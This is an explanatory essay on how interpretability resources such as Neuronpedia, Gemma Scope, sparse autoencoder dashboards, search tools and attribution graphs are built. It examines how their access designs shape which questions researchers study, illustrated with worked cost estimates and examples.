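# How the design of interpretability databases and viewers shapes the questions researchers ask

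## What interpretability resources contain and what each way in costs

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained AI models. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, transforms them layer by layer, and finishes with a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. No programmer chooses the numbers in between, so researchers have to discover what they mean. Many now work from shared resources: websites with a page for each small part of a model, search engines over those pages, downloadable files, and interfaces that let programs request the same data.

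Several of these resources hold the same measurements but arrange them differently, and the arrangement affects how long a question takes to answer. Looking up one part of a model takes a click on a website. Counting how many parts behave the same way may take weeks of clicking there but only a few minutes with a file, though the file would be a clumsy way to look up a single part. We need evidence to tell whether researchers then come to favour the quicker questions, and understanding that evidence requires a fairly exact idea of what the resources contain.

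### Units, activations and features

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, often a few thousand long. An activation is a number that measures how strongly one part of the model responds to a piece of input. A unit is any part of the model that a resource lists separately. It may be a neuron (the smallest computing element in a layer), an attention head (which carries information from one token to another), or a feature (explained below).

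Neurons are hard to catalogue because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share them. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) explains the hypothesis for a general reader. To separate the shared concepts, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of many thousands.

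The formal definition is short. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, give it for the SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its open Gemma 2 models. Let x be the list of n activations at one place in the model, for one token. An encoder computes a longer list of M numbers, f = σ(Wx + b), and a decoder tries to rebuild the original from it, x̂ = Vf + c. W, V, b and c are weights that training adjusts. In the smaller Gemma 2 model n is 2,304, and the narrowest SAEs have M = 16,384. The function σ sets most of the M entries to zero: each entry has its own threshold, below which it becomes zero and above which it passes unchanged. Training then minimises

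‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is λ times the number of non-zero entries in f. Raising λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. Nobody knows the right balance, so Gemma Scope includes several SAEs for each place in the model.

Each of the M entries corresponds to one column of V, a direction in the space of activations. Most databases call these directions features, but Lieberum and colleagues prefer "latents" and keep "feature" for the concepts that the language model itself may use. Their caution seems right, because an SAE is trained to reconstruct each activation from a small number of directions, and those directions may not each match a concept.

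### Dashboards, labels and Neuronpedia

After training, a feature has an index number but no name. A dashboard is a page about one unit, with the texts that activate it most, some summary statistics and a label. An automatic label is a short description that a language model writes. In the procedure Hussein and colleagues describe, researchers collect passages on which the feature fires and ask an ordinary language model what the passages have in common.

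Machines do the labelling because SAEs can have millions of features, far too many for people to interpret one by one. This problem is the starting point of *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. The research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Both models date from 2024, so the price today is probably lower. Even at the estimated Llama price, labelling a layer of 16,384 features would cost about $14.

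Neuronpedia, an open-source website, hosts dashboards and labels for many models. According to its founder Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, it began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and was for some months a game whose players wrote more than 10,000 explanations. It turned to serving SAE researchers in early 2024. In March 2025 Lin opened the code and released the public data, by then over 4 terabytes, covering 11 models, with more than 60 million features and similar units, 50 million labels and 3 billion activations. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, announced dashboards for another 64 million units across ten Gemma 3 models. In late 2026 Neuronpedia's home page lists 40 models and more than five terabytes of data, and its *Introduction*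 lists 8.6 million neurons in 10 models and over 36,000 attention heads in 37. According to its blog, *The Residual Stream*, the site expanded beyond features during 2026, adding in May a tool that translates activations into English and in June a browser for attention heads.

Neuronpedia's dashboard for feature 4563, from a Gemma Scope SAE on layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, is one example of what these resources contain. It labels the feature "technical references and structures related to API requests and data handling". Its statistics come from 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each, about 4.7 million tokens. The feature's density, the share of tokens on which it is active at all, is 0.261%, or about 12,300 tokens. A page can't fit that many examples, so a dashboard shows the strongest. Two more lists give the candidate next tokens whose scores the feature raises most and lowers most. The label would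 not lead a reader to expect that the lowered tokens include "MigrationBuilder" and "ProtoMessage", which look like names from computer code, or that the raised ones include "Picchu".

Another page shows how loosely a label can describe its feature. Feature 505 on layer 6 of GPT-2 Small has two automatic labels on Neuronpedia, each from a different language model. One is "keywords related to the term 'key'", and the other is about "Key" and "Keys" in connection with locations, species or entities. The tokens the feature promotes include "hole", "pad", "stroke" and "boards", the second halves of keyhole, keypad, keystroke and keyboards. A person viewing the page can see roughly what the feature does, but a program given only one label would classify the feature differently depending on which label it got.

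The strongest examples can also mislead. *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research*, which introduced the version of Neuronpedia for SAE researchers, gives this as the reason each page has a box where users can test a feature on their own text. Its example is a feature on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small that seemed to be about Star Wars. When tested on a new sentence about Obi-Wan and Palpatine, the feature did activate on those names.

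### Four access designs

An access design is a way to use a resource, defined by what researchers can look up, search, filter, combine or download, and within what limits. Neuronpedia has four access designs for largely the same data, which makes them convenient to compare.

A per-unit viewer is an interface whose basic page shows one unit. On Neuronpedia, a page's address consists of the model's name, the SAE's name and the feature's index, according to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*. Buttons lead to the previous and next index, but features with neighbouring indices have no particular relation in meaning, so paging through a layer is close to drawing features at random. A user who wants a particular feature has to know its index already.

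A searchable database supplies that number by taking a query and returning a list of units. The query can be a phrase, which the site compares with the labels, or a text, which the site runs through the model to find the features that respond most. In an example from Neuronpedia's documentation, the text is a sentence about Dickens's *Great Expectations*. When the user selects only the tokens of the title, the first result is a feature that activates on "Great". The user can also restrict the results to chosen layers. A text search uses the site's processors, so Neuronpedia saves the results for reuse.

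With a bulk release, researchers download the records or the SAE weights for all units at once. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can compute any feature's activation on any text, while records contain only what somebody has already computed on a particular sample. Gemma Scope provides the weights of more than 400 SAEs in its main set, with over 30 million features. Training them took more than a fifth of the compute used for GPT-3. Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* provides full exports of records for some SAEs, partly "to avoid hammering our server", and says that its staff can usually export others within 48 hours of an email.

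The server in that remark is the one behind the API, an interface through which programs request records or computations. A program specifies a model, an SAE and an index, and receives the dashboard's contents in a machine-readable format. It can also request new computations. Neuronpedia's *Steering* describes requests that add a feature to a model's activations while it generates text, to see how the output changes. The limit is 240 of these requests an hour.

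These designs suit two styles of research. A single-feature case study explains one unit, or a handful, in detail. The Star Wars test, which checks a guess from the dashboard against new sentences, is a first step towards one. A population-level analysis measures a property over all units, or over a random sample, and reports its distribution. For example, *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) samples 1,000 features, takes ten strong activations of each and scores them with a fixed rubric, keeping the feature's number and the type of SAE hidden. A feature passes if a single concept best explains at least six of the ten examples and no surface rule, such as an exact word or a punctuation mark, would be enough on its own. The result is the fraction of the 1,000 features that pass.

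### Rows, columns and the whole table

The table below illustrates the difference between the designs with invented activations for four features on five texts.

| Feature | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Text 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F2 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| F3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| F4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A feature's page in a viewer shows one row of the table, usually with the largest numbers first. A text search shows one column, so searching for text 3 returns F3, then F2, then F4. Finding what share of features fire on more than half of the texts takes more than a single row or column. F2 fires on four texts and F4 on all five, so the answer is two out of four, but working that out requires the whole table, or at least one summary number for each row.

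Partial views also distort in predictable ways. If a page shows only the top text for each feature, F2 appears with text 1 and a value of 7, and the reader misses 8 of its 15 units of activation. F1 and F2 then look nearly identical because text 1 is at the top for both, even though F1 responds only to texts 1 and 2 and F2 does not respond to text 2 at all. Text search can hide features too. F4 is active on every text but never ranks first, so a user who looks only at the top result will never see it.

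For the SAE that contains feature 4563, the full table has 16,384 features by 4.7 million tokens, or about 77 billion cells. Most of them are zeros. According to the SAE's file name, an average of 77 features are active per token, or about 0.5%, which still leaves about 360 million nonzero values for one SAE on one layer. Public databases store much less. The figures Lin gave in 2025, 3 billion activations for 60 million units, come to about fifty per unit. So even a complete download contains only each feature's strongest activations and summaries such as density. That is enough to study what activates a feature most, but to study its weaker responses, researchers usually have to recompute the activations from the weights.

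### What one question costs

After an hour of browsing, a newcomer might well ask what share of the layer's 16,384 features respond mainly to one word.

I assume that the SAE already exists and its records have been computed, and that a practised reader takes one minute to open a dashboard, look over the top texts and decide. I also assume that the API answers one request per second, returning the full record of one feature each time, though this is not a published rate.

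The job takes 16,384 minutes through the viewer, or about 273 hours, which is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. It takes about 4.6 hours through the API and can run unattended. With a download, it takes one scan of the file, and most of the effort goes into writing the script. The exact ratios mean little because they depend on the assumptions. For example, a reader who needed only fifteen seconds a page would finish in 68 hours. But under any reasonable assumptions, human labour grows with the number of features when researchers use a viewer, and hardly grows at all when they use the API or a download.

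A search box over labels cannot answer the question. It returns features whose labels resemble a phrase, so a user can find the "key" feature by searching for "key", but no phrase means "any one word, whichever it is". Searching for each word in an English dictionary would not work either, because the labels often leave the word out.

That last point comes from *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of almost exactly this question using Neuronpedia's data. The researchers first had to define "mainly" numerically. They took the twenty tokens with the highest activations for each feature. A feature passed if the relative gap between its highest activation, v₁, and its second highest, v₂, was at least 0.3, calculated as (v₁ − v₂)/v₁. A single word, counting its variants together, also had to fill at least 60% of the twenty places,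 and it had to be a whole word rather than a fragment. In layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, 331 of 24,576 features passed, or 1.35%. Across the whole model, the automatic label contained the word for only 64% of the features that passed.

The count depends heavily on the rule. GPT-2 Small has 294,912 features across its twelve layers. Cho and colleagues found 364 (0.12%) with the thresholds just described, 148 (0.05%) with stricter ones, and 7,171 (2.4%) with looser ones that also admitted fragments. The paper reports 1.48% rather than 0.12% because it divides the 364 features from all twelve layers by the width of a single layer. Its layer-by-layer counts for Gemma don't establish the share for a layer of 16,384 features either. They come from another method, which keeps only features in the top 1% of their layer on a similar gap measure, so the share could not have been much above 1%. *Tokenized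 SAEs* (2025) uses a much weaker test and reports that 24% of the features it examined are not activated by any single token, which implies that about three quarters are.

Besides saving hours, scanning records on disk lets a researcher try a second definition in a few minutes, and a careful researcher will try several and report the spread. A person who has just read 16,384 pages with one definition in mind is unlikely to start again. The way a resource provides access can also affect the definition itself. Cho and colleagues used twenty tokens because Neuronpedia's API exposed that many when they collected their data. With a later export of ten tokens per feature, the same thresholds gave 164 features instead of 364, though the two exports are not on a common scale and the number of tokens may not explain the whole drop.

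A researcher can use the viewer to estimate the share of one-word features without spending 273 hours reading every page. They can draw 1,000 index numbers at random and read those pages in about 17 hours. If the true share were 1.35%, the sample would contain about 13 or 14 one-word features, and the estimate would have a margin of error of roughly 0.7 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to rule out a share of 10%, but not to distinguish a layer at 1% from one at 1.5%. Sampling also leaves nearly all of the one-word features unidentified, which matters to anyone who wants to experiment on them.

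Testing whether each feature in the layer changes what the model writes would take 68 hours through Neuronpedia, at 240 steering requests an hour and just one request per feature. Downloading the records would not shorten this, since they contain no steering results. A group with the weights and its own hardware could run the tests without the hourly limit.

### Streetlights, affordances and doable problems

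Only records of use, such as the query logs of the astronomy database SkyServer, can show what people go on to ask, so knowing how much effort each kind of access takes is not enough. Three older ideas do describe how that effort and the interfaces might affect research, but they are easy to confuse.

The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where the data already is. It is named after a joke about a man who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there, and economists have studied it in genetics research. An affordance is an action that a tool encourages, such as browsing with a "Next" button or testing with a box for custom text. The term comes from the psychologist James Gibson, and designers later adopted it. The sociologist Joan Fujimura, who studied cancer research in the 1980s, called a problem "doable" when the experiment, the laboratory's resources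 and the interests of the wider scientific world fit together.

The three accounts lead to different expectations about the one-word question. On the streetlight account, researchers count one-word features in GPT-2 and Gemma because those models have public SAEs, and they would start counting them in another model if it had a good release. If affordances matter, changing the front page should change the questions researchers ask, even if the records stay the same. Fujimura's idea suggests that either change might not be enough by itself. A free download does little for a group that has nobody to write the scan or whose reviewers aren't interested in the percentage.

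## Viewers that show one neuron, feature or prompt at a time

Researchers who wanted to look at a single neuron once had to write code, run it over a dataset and wait for the results. Per-unit viewers removed that work by computing the results for every unit in advance. Today's dashboards are modeled on four of these viewers, launched between 2020 and 2023.

### From Microscope to Neuronpedia

In 2020 OpenAI released Microscope, a viewer for eight or nine models that classify images (the announcement, OpenAI's *Microscope*, gives both numbers). Each page mainly shows a feature visualisation, an image that a program adjusts step by step until it activates a neuron as strongly as possible. Making these images for a whole network can take hundreds of hours of GPU time, but once they were ready, a researcher could look at a neuron in seconds instead of minutes. OpenAI credits that speed with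 the discovery of high-low frequency detectors, neurons that respond where fine texture meets coarse texture. Researchers found them during the Circuits project, which tried to explain image models through single neurons and the connections between them.

Microscope also gave every neuron a link, so that readers could check each other's claims. OpenAI's example is the claim that neuron 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1, an image classifier, detects cars by combining a wheel detector with a window detector. A reader can check what each of the three neurons responds to by following its link, but would also need the weights between them to check that the car detector uses the other two.

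Feature visualisation works badly for text, since a program can't adjust a word gradually the way it adjusts a pixel. Neuroscope, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda released in 2022, instead shows the real passages that activate each neuron most. Nanda wanted newcomers to be able to browse it and find neurons worth investigating. One such neuron, number 456 in a small one-layer model, responds to "the" after "love" in what look like comments on craft blogs. A companion tool, Interactive Neuroscope, computes activations on text the user types in.

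OpenAI's neuron viewer followed in 2023 and added labels that GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2's neurons. To score a label, OpenAI had GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from the label alone, then compared the predictions with the real activations (*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*). The viewer made it quick to judge a single label against the evidence, and OpenAI also published the labels as a dataset.

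Neuronpedia began with data from Neuroscope and OpenAI's project, and as of late 2026 it is online and still adding models. Its dashboards combine Neuroscope's top-activating passages with the neuron viewer's automatic labels. Users can also save a list of features and link to it in a write-up, as Joseph Bloom did with features from SAEs he trained on GPT-2 Small.

All these pages help show what makes a unit respond. They help much less with where the response comes from or how the model uses it, although Neuronpedia does show which tokens a feature directly promotes. A reader also cannot tell from one page whether the unit is unique or has many near-copies.

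### What the strongest examples hide

A list of the strongest examples covers very little of a unit's behaviour. Feature 4563, the "API requests" feature, is active on about 12,300 tokens in Neuronpedia's sample, so a list of twenty contains 0.16% of them. This small share matters more because the twenty are not typical.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron's strongest examples often suggest different meanings in different datasets. They ran sentences from four datasets through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and compared the strongest examples from each dataset for the same neuron. Neuron 221 seemed to have a simple meaning within each dataset. Its strongest examples among trivia questions were about song lyrics. On Wikipedia they described historical events or began with dates, and in a collection of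 books they were about taking objects out of containers. A researcher who had only one of these datasets would have had no reason to doubt the pattern.

According to the paper, the illusion has two causes. BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together, so the few sentences that activate a neuron most tend to resemble each other whatever the neuron does, and ordinary text collections each cover only a small part of possible English. Linear combinations of neurons produced the same illusion. An SAE feature is also a direction that combines many neurons, so moving from neurons to features does not remove the danger.

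Drawing examples from the model's training data avoids the narrowest slices, but ranking them by activation can still hide most of what a neuron does. Suppose a neuron responds to 100 passages of song lyrics with an average activation of 8 and to 10,000 passages about dates with an average of 5. If the activations in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, about nineteen of the twenty strongest examples will be lyrics, even though lyrics are only about 1% of the passages the neuron responds to.

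Features from newer methods have the same problem. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) studied how a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and found a feature that contributes to the answer but activates more strongly on the word "synergy". Someone reading that feature's page from the top would see "synergy" first and might never connect the feature with basketball.

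The same researchers made several labelling mistakes in arithmetic, where they could check their labels. They plotted the activation of each feature in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. One feature responds when the first number ends in 6 and the second ends in 9. They had looked at ordinary text examples and concluded that it detects sums ending in 5, because a 5 came next in those texts. A feature that detected all such sums would respond to ten of the hundred possible pairs of final digits, including 2 and 3. Few subjects allow such a complete check, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their labels for vaguer features, such as those involved in refusing requests, are worse.

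Tests of explanations can have the same bias. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues write in *Beyond Top Activations* that crowdsourced evaluations usually ask people to judge an explanation only against the inputs with the highest activations, which makes the results unreliable. The explanation "song lyrics" for the invented neuron would score very well on such a test.

Designers of viewers have responded by also showing weaker examples, and their method of choosing them matters. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method, which sorts a feature's activations into quantiles (groups of equal size) and picks random texts from each. With ten groups, the top one for the invented neuron would hold about 1,010 passages, only about 95 of them lyrics. Two random picks from that group would miss the lyrics about four times out of five. Ameisen and colleagues instead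 show the strongest examples, then others at steps between the maximum activation and zero. With this method, researchers would see lyrics near the top and dates in the middle. A page using quantiles needs a separate list of the strongest examples to show both as reliably.

A density histogram, which plots how many tokens produce each level of activation, can hint that examples are missing, because two separate humps suggest two kinds of text. But it doesn't show what the texts are, and in the invented case the hump for lyrics would be a hundred times smaller than the one for dates.

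Some viewers have a box where a reader can test a guess by typing in new text. Feature 10487 on layer 4 of GPT-2 Small has two automatic labels on Neuronpedia. Both are about video game titles, but only one mentions version numbers after the title. Typing in a sentence that names a game without a version would help a reader choose between them. This test takes little effort, but it works best when the reader already has two hypotheses. Someone who has seen only dates in a neuron's examples has no particular reason to try a song lyric.

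### A game about single neurons

Players of Neuronpedia's early game described a neuron in a phrase, as GPT-4 had done in OpenAI's project, and a language model scored their answers. It later became a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Lin reports that half of the more than 10,000 explanations scored higher than GPT-4's. That was a good result for volunteers, but the first version showed existing explanations, so players could improve on GPT-4's answers.

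The game was meant to collect training data for models that would explain neurons accurately. Lin dropped it in early 2024 because it served "one facet of a specific research question" and he wanted to help more researchers with a wider range of interests. The format was narrow, since a player who noticed two unrelated patterns had to join them with an "or", and the game could not use observations about how two neurons worked together. Coverage was also a problem, because 10,000 explanations would have covered little more than a quarter of GPT-2 Small's 36,864 neurons even if each had described a different neuron.

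### Seeing a whole layer

A per-unit viewer works only after the user has chosen a unit. In *Interactive Layerscope*, chris-lons and victorlf4 report that they could not tell which neuron to look at in Interactive Neuroscope, so they built a version that takes a text and draws the activations of every neuron in a layer at once. Their example shows layer 7 on a list of the powers of 10. A user can start from a text, notice which neurons stand out, and then look those up. They thought this version was most useful for smaller models, whose layers have a manageable number of neurons.

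Layerscope still shows one text at a time. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) had already mapped a layer's behaviour over a million images, a year before Microscope. It argued that image models rarely use neurons in isolation, so even a complete set of pages about single neurons would be hard to interpret.

To make an atlas, the researchers ran a million randomly chosen images through InceptionV1 and recorded one layer's activations for a random patch of each. Each patch gave a list of perhaps 512 numbers. An algorithm called UMAP arranged the lists on a flat map so that similar ones were close together. The researchers then laid a grid over the map, averaged the activations in each cell and generated a feature visualisation of each average. In the atlas of one middle layer, animal heads shade into fur, then into legs and feet, and then into the ground under them.

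An atlas can also be a starting point for questions about one category. When the researchers dimmed every cell that did not contribute to the answer "fireboat", the cells showing windows, cranes and water remained. The windows cell contributed even more to "streetcar" than to "fireboat". Microscope users could find this only if they happened to open the right neurons and compare them.

Averages and maps also distort the data. The atlas includes only what occurs in the million images, and a path that looks smooth on the flat map may not be smooth in the original 512 dimensions. Averaging within a cell can also hide a rare combination. The atlas is therefore better for finding questions to ask than for measuring how common something is.

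### How an attribution graph works

An attribution graph determines which features a researcher examines by including only those that contributed to one output on one prompt. For example, Ameisen and colleagues explain the method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which an 18-layer model completes with "DAG".

The method uses a substitute for part of the model. Each layer of a language model has attention heads and a block of neurons called the MLP, which processes each token separately. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it is trained to produce the MLP's output from the MLP's input, again through a few active features. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and can contribute to all later ones. The largest for the 18-layer model has 10 million features. When it replaces all the MLPs, the most likely next token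 stays the same on about half of the test prompts.

The researchers correct the substitute for each prompt so that it gives exactly the original output. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's, and they hold the attention patterns and some scaling factors at the values they had on that prompt. With these corrections, they can also calculate the direct effect of one feature on another by simple multiplication.

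The nodes of the graph are the tokens of the prompt, the features active at each position, the error terms and the likely next tokens. The edge from node s to node t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. If one earlier feature contributes 3 and another contributes −1, the total is 2. One backward pass through the model gives all the edges into one node, and a program repeats this for node after node. It takes from a few seconds for a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two for one with 14 billion, according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

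Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The program ignores the signs of the edges and rescales them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If A is now the table of these rescaled edges, then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

gives the total influence of each node on every other, over paths of any length. By default, the program keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The figures that Ameisen and colleagues give for another acronym prompt illustrate the cost of a simpler picture. The completeness score, explained below, falls as more of the influence comes from nodes that the graph omits.

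| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The researcher then reads the features' pages and groups similar features into "supernodes". For instance, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but only its first letter matters for this prompt, so the researcher puts them in one supernode. The finished drawing has paths from each of the three words to features that favour its first letter, and from those to features that favour "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, for example by clustering, but found no method that covered every case they needed.

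A graph of this kind is a hypothesis. Researchers test it by changing features in the original model and observing the output. For the sum 36 + 59, suppressing the features for the final 6 makes Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 98 instead of 95, as if it were adding 9 and 9 in the ones place. Suppressing the features for the final 9 should then give 92, as if it were adding 6 and 6, but the model answers 91. The graph correctly showed that final digits follow a separate path, but it did not predict the exact result.

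### What the two scores measure

The error terms in a graph are the parts of the computation that the transcoder failed to capture. Two scores measure how much they matter. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back through features to the prompt. The completeness score averages the share of each node's input that does not come from error terms, giving more weight to influential nodes.

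Suppose an output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error term, and the feature gets half of its input from a word in the prompt and half from another error term. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, because it counts only the paths from the prompt to the output that avoid error terms. The completeness score averages the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error terms, with a weight of 1 for the output and 0.8 for the feature. This gives (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / 1.8, or about 0.67.

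Long chains therefore lower the replacement score much more than the completeness score. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues compared their cross-layer transcoder with ordinary transcoders that work on one layer each. Completeness was nearly the same, at 0.80 and 0.78, but the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. Path length probably accounts for most of this difference. They report average path lengths of 2.3 steps for the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 for the single-layer ones. If each step kept the share given by the completeness score, the replacement scores would be 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40. The match is only rough, and the average path lengths may not describe that prompt, but it suggests that a low replacement score can come from many small losses as well as from one large loss.

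A graph with high scores may still misrepresent how the original model works. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed features in the model, the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's influence scores. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but became much worse over many layers. Ameisen and colleagues also chose not to score their final drawings, which leave out necessary but uninteresting features such as "this is a math problem". Neuronpedia's release post *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* announced scores for both the full graph and the smaller graph that a user selects, so readers can now see how much the smaller one leaves out.

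### Why graphs lead to case studies of prompts

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a free library for making graphs and an interface on Neuronpedia where anyone could try their own prompts. It also invited people to find interesting circuits in some graphs that nobody had analysed yet. Hanna and colleagues, who wrote the library, point out that earlier tools required researchers to assemble a dataset and define a measure of the behaviour first. Their library needs only a single prompt. This made it much easier to start a project, but also made a single prompt the natural scope for one.

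Hanna and colleagues believe that tools had already affected what people studied. Many libraries existed for training SAEs but few for finding circuits. They say there was abundant research on features but little that assembled features into circuits, and they blame the technical difficulty. This is plausible, but they had a new tool to recommend, and circuit research might have been scarce partly because it is harder with any tool.

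The method's results also depend on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, but found none. The model has many features that make "during" more likely, each in its own contexts, so two graphs of the same behaviour may share few nodes. A researcher has to decide which features correspond before comparing the graphs.

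The graph also treats attention patterns as fixed, so when the model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph traces the letter back to features on the correct option but doesn't show why the model attended to that option. Inactive features are missing too. The model answers questions about unfamiliar people with "I don't know" partly because certain features are active. Names it recognises switch those features off, so they don't appear in graphs for familiar people. To find them, the researchers had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the invented "Michael Batkin". Neuronpedia's "Remix" button, which lets users edit a graph's prompt and make a new graph, suits comparisons of this size but doesn't help much with a thousand prompts.

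In principle, the transcoder's weights describe connections that hold for every prompt. But most large weights turned out to be noise, linking features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues reduced the noise by multiplying each weight by E[a(s)a(t)] / E[a(t)], where a(s) and a(t) are the activations of the source and target features and E is the average over many texts. A connection then counts only if both features tend to be active at once. Many more of the top connections made sense after this correction, but it misses cases where one feature keeps another inactive. Their clearest picture of connections across prompts was for a narrow domain, the 2,931 features prominent in two-digit addition. Their companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku consists of nine case studies.

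### Reading many graphs

A computer that makes one graph a minute can make a thousand in about 17 hours. At an hour per graph, a person would need 25 weeks of full-time work to read and group them. People still do this reading and grouping in recent research, including *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), where human experts derive the final circuit from each graph.

Giuseppe Birardi replaced the grouping step with fixed rules in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025). A language model writes prompts with the same structure as the original, a program records how each feature responds to them, and the rules group the features by their pattern of responses. To test a group, Birardi swaps its features for others and compares the effect with that of random features from the same layers. In tests on US capitals, the resulting small graphs had a replacement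 score of about 0.54 and a completeness score of about 0.83. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, an earlier account of the project, reports evidence from one small model and short factual prompts.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use a simpler method in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They give a language model the descriptions of a graph's features and ask it to group the features. They tested the method on questions with a hidden intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model being studied has to get from Dallas to Texas before it can answer Austin. The method produced a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts, and its groups scored as well as those made by people on automated measures of interpretability. But the language model groups features by their descriptions, so a misleading description can still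 put a feature in the wrong group. *ADAG* (2026) is another attempt to describe the graphs automatically.

The 97 out of 100 result is a population-level measurement, but of a behaviour chosen in advance. Patel and colleagues also annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text completions and had a language model flag the interesting ones for people to examine. This makes finding a good case study much faster, but the flagged graphs can't be used to estimate how common a mechanism is, because they were selected for being interesting.

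*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) moves further from case studies. It makes a graph for each step of a model's written reasoning and looks for structural differences between the graphs of correct and faulty steps. Researchers need many graphs from the start to find which properties predict an error, and they don't have to write a narrative explanation of each one.

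### Reading activations as words

Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian Lens in July 2026. For a given place in the model, it lists words that the model is ready to output, whether or not it later writes them. It does not use features or their labels. The lens derives the words from each activation's average effect on later output over many contexts, according to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026).

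In an example on Neuronpedia, a Qwen model correctly gives the number of legs on the animal that spins webs without writing out any reasoning, and the top word in the lens is "spiders". Users can also swap one concept for another to see whether the answer changes, although in smaller models it is easy to make the swap too strong. Neuronpedia offers ready-made lenses for 36 models.

Natural Language Autoencoders, another Anthropic method from 2026, use a passage of English to describe an activation. One part writes the description and a second part tries to reconstruct the activation from it. Andy Xu trained a small version for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Neuronpedia's staff found it surprisingly good on simple concepts, but could not get it to reproduce more complex results, such as a model planning ahead in a poem.

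Both interfaces show one prompt at a time, but the Jacobian Lens's output is easier to combine across prompts. The lens gives words from the model's fixed vocabulary, so a program could count how often "spiders" appears over a thousand prompts without grouping any features. Free descriptions are harder to count because two sentences can express the same idea in different words. However, a contributor to the discussion of *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* classes the lens among methods that find a model's variables rather than its algorithms. The lens can reveal that the model represents "spiders", but a researcher who wants to know how the model got from "spins webs" to "spiders" still needs something like an attribution graph.

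## Searching a feature database by label or by text

Neuronpedia's search tools let users find a feature without knowing its index number. They cover 50 million features, according to Neuronpedia's home page. Each of the three kinds of search ranks features by a different number, so two people interested in the same subject can end up studying different features if they use different searches.

### Three searches and their rankings

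Neuronpedia's "Search Explanations" searches automatic labels by meaning, according to the site's technical guide, reproduced on the software index ecosyste.ms. An OpenAI model turns the search phrase into an embedding, a list of 256 numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings. The site then finds features whose labels have nearby embeddings, so a search for "cat" also returns labels such as "feline", "tabby" and "animal". On Neuronpedia's *Llama3.1-8B* page, users can search the whole site, one release, one model or a choice of SAEs this way.

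Matching by meaning saves users from guessing the exact word in a label, but it makes features hard to count. The results move gradually from "cat" to "animal" with no clear cutoff, so the length of the list doesn't show how many cat features a model has. Users also can't easily show that a feature is absent, because there is always a nearest label, even if it's a poor match.

According to Neuronpedia's documentation, the site's text search, "Search via Inference", by default ranks features by their highest activation on any token. If the user selects particular tokens, it ranks them by the sum of their activations on those tokens.

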